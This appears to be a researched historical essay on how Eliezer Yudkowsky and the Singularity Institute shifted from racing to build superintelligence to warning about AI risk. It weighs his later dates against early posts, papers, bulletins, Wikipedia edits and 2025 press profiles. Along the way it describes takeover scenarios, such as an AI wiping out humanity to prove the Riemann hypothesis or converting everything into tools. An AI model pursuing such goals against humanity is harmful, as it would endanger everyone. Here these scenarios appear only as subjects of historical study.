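The arithmetic in the second step is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life has a meaning, and that if it does, building a superintelligence is worth 10 and not building one is worth 0. Building then scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, and not building scores 0. If every outcome in a meaningless world were worth 100 instead of 0, the scores would be 91 and 90, so building would still score 1 higher. The argument's mistake is to leave out the possibility that a superintelligence might pursue a goal unrelated to right and wrong, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind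 able to discover what was right would feel bound to do it.

Two mailing-list posts fit this account. Both are probably by Yudkowsky, since they make his arguments. *Re: Singularity-worship*, from December 1996, defends the claim that "The Powers will be ethical", where the Powers are superintelligences. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, from September 1998, accepts that superintelligences might erase humanity for the sake of "simple efficiency", and that the only reward for working towards the Singularity might be a painful death, but treats neither possibility as a reason to stop. If Yudkowsky wrote the second post, he had considered that AI might kill everyone, and had decided to go ahead anyway, almost two years before he helped to found the institute.

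In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalls that he began to fear nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998. Other technology enthusiasts were arguing that people could easily defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons, perhaps with walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he noticed for the first time that humanity's survival was at risk. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so everyone should work on it at full speed. He had already been planning to do that, "but now, with a different reason".

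Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, presented the race against nanotechnology as the reason for the whole plan. If his later memory is right, he had wanted to build a superintelligence before he had that reason, and the danger from nanotechnology gave him a better argument for building one.

The first doubt about AI itself came in 2000, when Brian Atkins was already funding the institute. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky says he realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Atkins was probably one of them. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to pay for something he would regret, and he feared that others with the same preference would oppose the project. He therefore began working out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality in case there was no true morality to discover. He thought he was fixing a small flaw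 in a nearly perfect theory.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, published on 24 September 2008, Yudkowsky described the next stage as a slow retreat. Because he now had a contingency plan, he could safely begin to doubt his old theory. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, without ever having to admit one enormous mistake. He gave up the open-source project but otherwise kept his strategy, and the institute still planned to start programming as soon as it had enough money.

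He says that his "folly broke" when he understood what he called an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future towards a narrow range of outcomes. He had been thinking about two examples, natural selection and human intelligence, which he saw as opposites. Then he invented a third for a science fiction story, a physical effect that could force a particular outcome without thinking. He looked for what the three had in common and saw that such a process could steer the future anywhere, depending on the goal someone put into it. He looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

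In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." This was hard, he wrote, because other AI researchers respected people who were writing code or who needed only money to start. He also stopped comparing himself with rivals, reasoning that even the best project could still kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem did not depend on how good the other projects were.

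### His dates and the public record

Yudkowsky was more confident of the year by the end of the series. According to GreaterWrong (2008), a site that mirrors LessWrong's posts, he published *My Naturalistic Awakening*, with its warning about his memory, on 25 September, and gave the date of late 2002 five days later. He did not explain how he settled on that date, but the order of events supports it. He says the insight came after he put a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* online and a reader, Emil Gilliam, suggested that he was keeping too close to the human mind. The institute released that paper in April 2002.

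The table compares his dates with the closest public documents.

| What changed | His date | Closest public document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology | 1997 or 1998 | *The Plan to Singularity*, January 2000 | Document two or three years later |
| He began working on an AI's morality | 2000 | His announcement of a subpaper on Friendly AI, September 2000 | Months at most |
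| He saw that his kind of AI would kill everyone | Late 2002 | *Creating Friendly AI*, April 2001 | Document about a year and a half earlier |
| He decided to stop until he knew how to make AI safe | Late 2002 | The institute's bulletin, May 2004 | Document about a year and a half later |

The third row is the strangest, because Yudkowsky seems to have published the insight earlier than he later recalled having it. In 2008 he wrote that in 2001 he had not thought he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. But *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that kills everyone to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which differs from the paperclip maker only in its goal. A reader who commented on *My Naturalistic Awakening* also thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered being intensely relieved when the book came out.

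Yudkowsky explains that he had understood the danger without feeling it. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people but does not wear a seat belt. Nobody can check what he felt in 2001, but his behaviour fits the comparison. He had written that the future of humanity was at stake, and within weeks of finishing the book he was working on Flare again. On this account, in late 2002 he stopped accepting his own arguments for taking the risk, though he learned little about what an AI might do.

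A message from 9 December 2002 makes even that less clear. A reader called Dynamically Linked quoted it in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In the quoted message, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but thought this would need at least $100 million a year and a way round the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration. Nobody was willing to pay, he wrote, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking", so the institute worked on AI. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky had written this before or after his realisation. If it was after, he no longer planned to write code but still saw AI as the way to the Singularity, partly because time was short.

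The public record changed slowly. Yudkowsky admitted to Hibbard that his theory was incomplete five to seven months after he realised it, and the institute promised to wait for a proof a year after that. But in the same bulletin as the promise, the institute told supporters that its seed AI design was close to completion, and it was looking for programmers. This seems inconsistent with its only researcher having decided eighteen months earlier that he did not know how to build an AI. Perhaps he had meant that he did not know how to make one safe, or the institute was presenting its progress favourably to donors.

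Yudkowsky's remark that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is "completely obsolete" fits the date he gave in 2008. He probably wrote it before the blog posts, so he seems to have settled on the end of 2002 before he told the story in public. But he did not apply this cutoff strictly, since on the same page he calls *Levels of Organization*, a 2002 paper, a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. On his home page, he has also used a different cutoff, telling readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was written by a different person with the same name. The "completely obsolete" remark is therefore good evidence that he rejected *Creating Friendly AI*, but weaker evidence of exactly when he did so.

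The comments under the 2008 post show how far Yudkowsky had moved by then. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected that making an AI Friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one. Legg argued that if Yudkowsky insisted on doing the safety work first, somebody else would win the race, and Yudkowsky's work was unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that people had to put their rivals and "the ticking clock" out of their minds to see what the problem required. In 2001 he had made the opposite argument, that a careful group should hurry because careless groups would not wait. Legg was right that Yudkowsky's new position, which protects the world from his own mistakes, does nothing about mistakes made by others.

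An outside critic who read old papers and mailing lists to learn how concern about AI developed sees less of a turning point in Yudkowsky's history. The critic wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that "some dramatic and confident belief" seemed to have guided his work at each stage. The documents partly support this, since Yudkowsky was confident first about the race with nanotechnology and then that Friendliness would be easy to add. He might have been equally confident of his next set of beliefs. Such confidence bears on whether people should trust his forecasts, but it isn't evidence against dating his change of mind to late 2002.

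### Where the 2005 date comes from

Of three copies of Wikipedia's article on the institute, only the newest dates its turn to risk to 2005. That copy, titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and kept on a Hungarian university's server, says Yudkowsky founded the institute "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence", but that it had "focused since 2005" on the risks. The November 2005 version opens with the goal of Friendly AI, and the April 2011 version says the founders wanted to develop safe AI software from the start.

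The editors cited three articles for the original purpose: one from the *Financial Times* in 2014, one from the *New Yorker* and one from the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk. For the change in 2005 they cited only the *New Yorker* article, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), which is a profile of Nick Bostrom. It says that in 2005 the institute "began to operate out of Silicon Valley", and that its primary founder, Yudkowsky, published "a stream of literature on the dangers of A.I." Khatchadourian's point was that the transhumanist movement was maturing, and he mentioned two other events from the same year, the publication of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the founding of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He did not say that the Singularity Institute had changed its purpose, or that Yudkowsky had begun to write about the dangers only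 after the move.

The story of the changed purpose comes from the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI* (2015), which draws on interviews with people at the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, whom it describes as the executive director, said with amusement that "the Institute was founded to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". *MIRI* adds that "it wasn't long before" Yudkowsky realised that the more important challenge was doing this safely. It gives no date, but "it wasn't long" after 2000 suits 2001 or 2002 better than 2005.

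Wikipedia's editors therefore seem to have taken the change of mind from one article and the year from the other. The *New Yorker* profile appeared in November 2015, so they cannot have cited it for the date before then. Some of the other references have access dates in late August 2018, which suggests that someone was revising the article then. The claim with this source was therefore added at least ten years after the event it describes.

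Editors have since removed the year from the article's opening but left the statement in its history section that the institute began operating in Silicon Valley in 2005 and focused on the risks. The institute gave practical reasons for the move, but anyone reading this statement will naturally assume that the move and the new focus were connected.

The documents from before 2005 fit the claim badly. By then the institute had published a book on Friendly AI, argued with Hibbard about accidental catastrophe, promised to wait for a proof, and run a public campaign against Asimov's laws. The later documents fit it little better. In April 2006 the institute's main goal was still to ensure "the creation of beneficial AI", in 2008 it paid for OpenCog, and the sentence about accelerating the Singularity was still online around 2011. The institute did not put reducing risk first in any statement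 found from before 2010.

### How people tell the story now

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that nobody should build a superintelligence with current methods. Journalists covering Yudkowsky that autumn mostly left out the institute's early aim of hastening the Singularity.

*A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a *New York Times* profile, calls Yudkowsky a "doomsday preacher" who has warned against powerful AI "for the last two decades". An Indian newspaper reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*, with a summary saying that he had been "warning everyone for the last 20 years". The figure may be rounded, but readers of either version could easily conclude that the warnings began in 2005. Yudkowsky had been publishing them since 2001.

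McLauchlan's *Judgment day*, in the *New Zealand Listener*, introduces the institute as promoting the argument behind "much of his [Yudkowsky's] life's work", that building superintelligence would be fatal. This is a fair description of the institute in 2025, but not of its whole history, which includes years when Yudkowsky was trying to build a superintelligence.

A hostile article in the New Statesman (2025) says only one thing about the early years, that Peter Thiel provided early funding. The earliest support from Thiel found for this report went to the first Singularity Summit in 2006. Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the founding money, so the article does not help explain what the first donors thought they were paying for.

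The You On AI Field Guide's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a recent web page, does include the early aim, saying that Yudkowsky co-founded the institute "not to warn about AI but to build it faster" because he was convinced that a superintelligence would solve every other problem humanity faced. This is close to what the founders wrote in 2000, and closer still to what Yudkowsky remembered of 1996. The page leaves out nanotechnology, his stated reason for the deadline.

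The institute has been more willing than most journalists to admit how it began. Muehlhauser's remark of 2015 is the clearest retelling found from someone speaking for it, but he first visited in 2011 and was passing on what he had learned from others. The Future of Life Institute's article also says that the Singularity Institute took its new name in 2013 "in order to refocus" on the science of well-behaved AI. At the time, the Singularity Institute said only that it wanted to avoid confusion with Singularity University. A later writer had given a practical decision a larger purpose, as also happened with the move to California.

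### Four readings of the record

Some early evidence suggests that the institute worried about AI from the start. By September 2000, two months after the founding, Yudkowsky had begun a paper on Friendly AI and was discussing how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. He later recalled starting this work partly out of loyalty to Atkins, who was funding the institute. The institute's tax return for 2000 reportedly gives its purpose as creating a "friendly" AI. Even *The Plan to Singularity* includes provisional goals for an AI that might take off unexpectedly.

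*The Plan to Singularity* is also the strongest evidence against this reading. Yudkowsky wrote it at length and thought hard about how humanity might die, but still concluded that people could not risk being picky about what kind of Singularity they got. He kept this conclusion when he revised the document for the institute later that year. If he wrote the 1998 post, it would be even stronger evidence, because its writer foresaw that superintelligences might kill everyone and did not consider this an objection.

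The institute's publications show a change around 2001. In April it issued a book-length draft on safety, and in June guidelines for other projects. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that beyond the problem of creating a mind lies the question of whether its creation "will benefit the world", a question he had not asked in the previous year's plan. From then on, the institute wanted an AI only if it was Friendly. Judged by the institute's public statements, this was arguably a larger change than any that followed.

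However, "Why Work Toward the Singularity", which the institute put online for newcomers in October 2002, almost certainly still gave accelerating the Singularity as the first part of the institute's mission, more than a year after the book. The book's policy chapter also confirms that the institute had kept its original purpose and added a condition to it.

The case for 2002 or 2003 rests on Yudkowsky's testimony. He was the institute's only researcher, he dates the change to late 2002, and the story does not flatter him. His later behaviour is consistent with it. In 2001 he was prepared to launch an imperfect AI if waiting was more dangerous, but by 2004 the institute would not even start without a proof. Calls for haste also faded from new writing during these years.

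*Creating Friendly AI* is the hardest document to reconcile with this reading, because it already contains so much of what Yudkowsky says he realised in late 2002. The reading fits the paper if what changed then was what he was willing to do about the danger, but not if he first discovered the danger then. The reading also dates only the change in Yudkowsky's own thinking, and the institute kept sending supporters its old advice to accelerate AI until at least May 2004.

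Those who date the change to 2005 can reply that an organisation may worry about something for years before making it the focus of its work. That year the institute moved to where it could reach researchers and donors. Yudkowsky gave talks on AI and existential risk, and he was working on his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By November, an encyclopedia article that people close to the institute had probably helped to write began with Friendly AI and did not call for an earlier Singularity. Before 2005 the institute had mostly addressed people who already believed in the Singularity, and it was now explaining the danger to a wider audience.

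But the institute had tried to reach a much wider audience with "3 Laws Unsafe" in July 2004. The strongest evidence against a change of focus in 2005 is its bulletin of May 2004, published nine months before the move. In it, the institute said that it existed to pursue Friendly AI, asked for money to finish the theory, and put off its own AI project until it had a proof.
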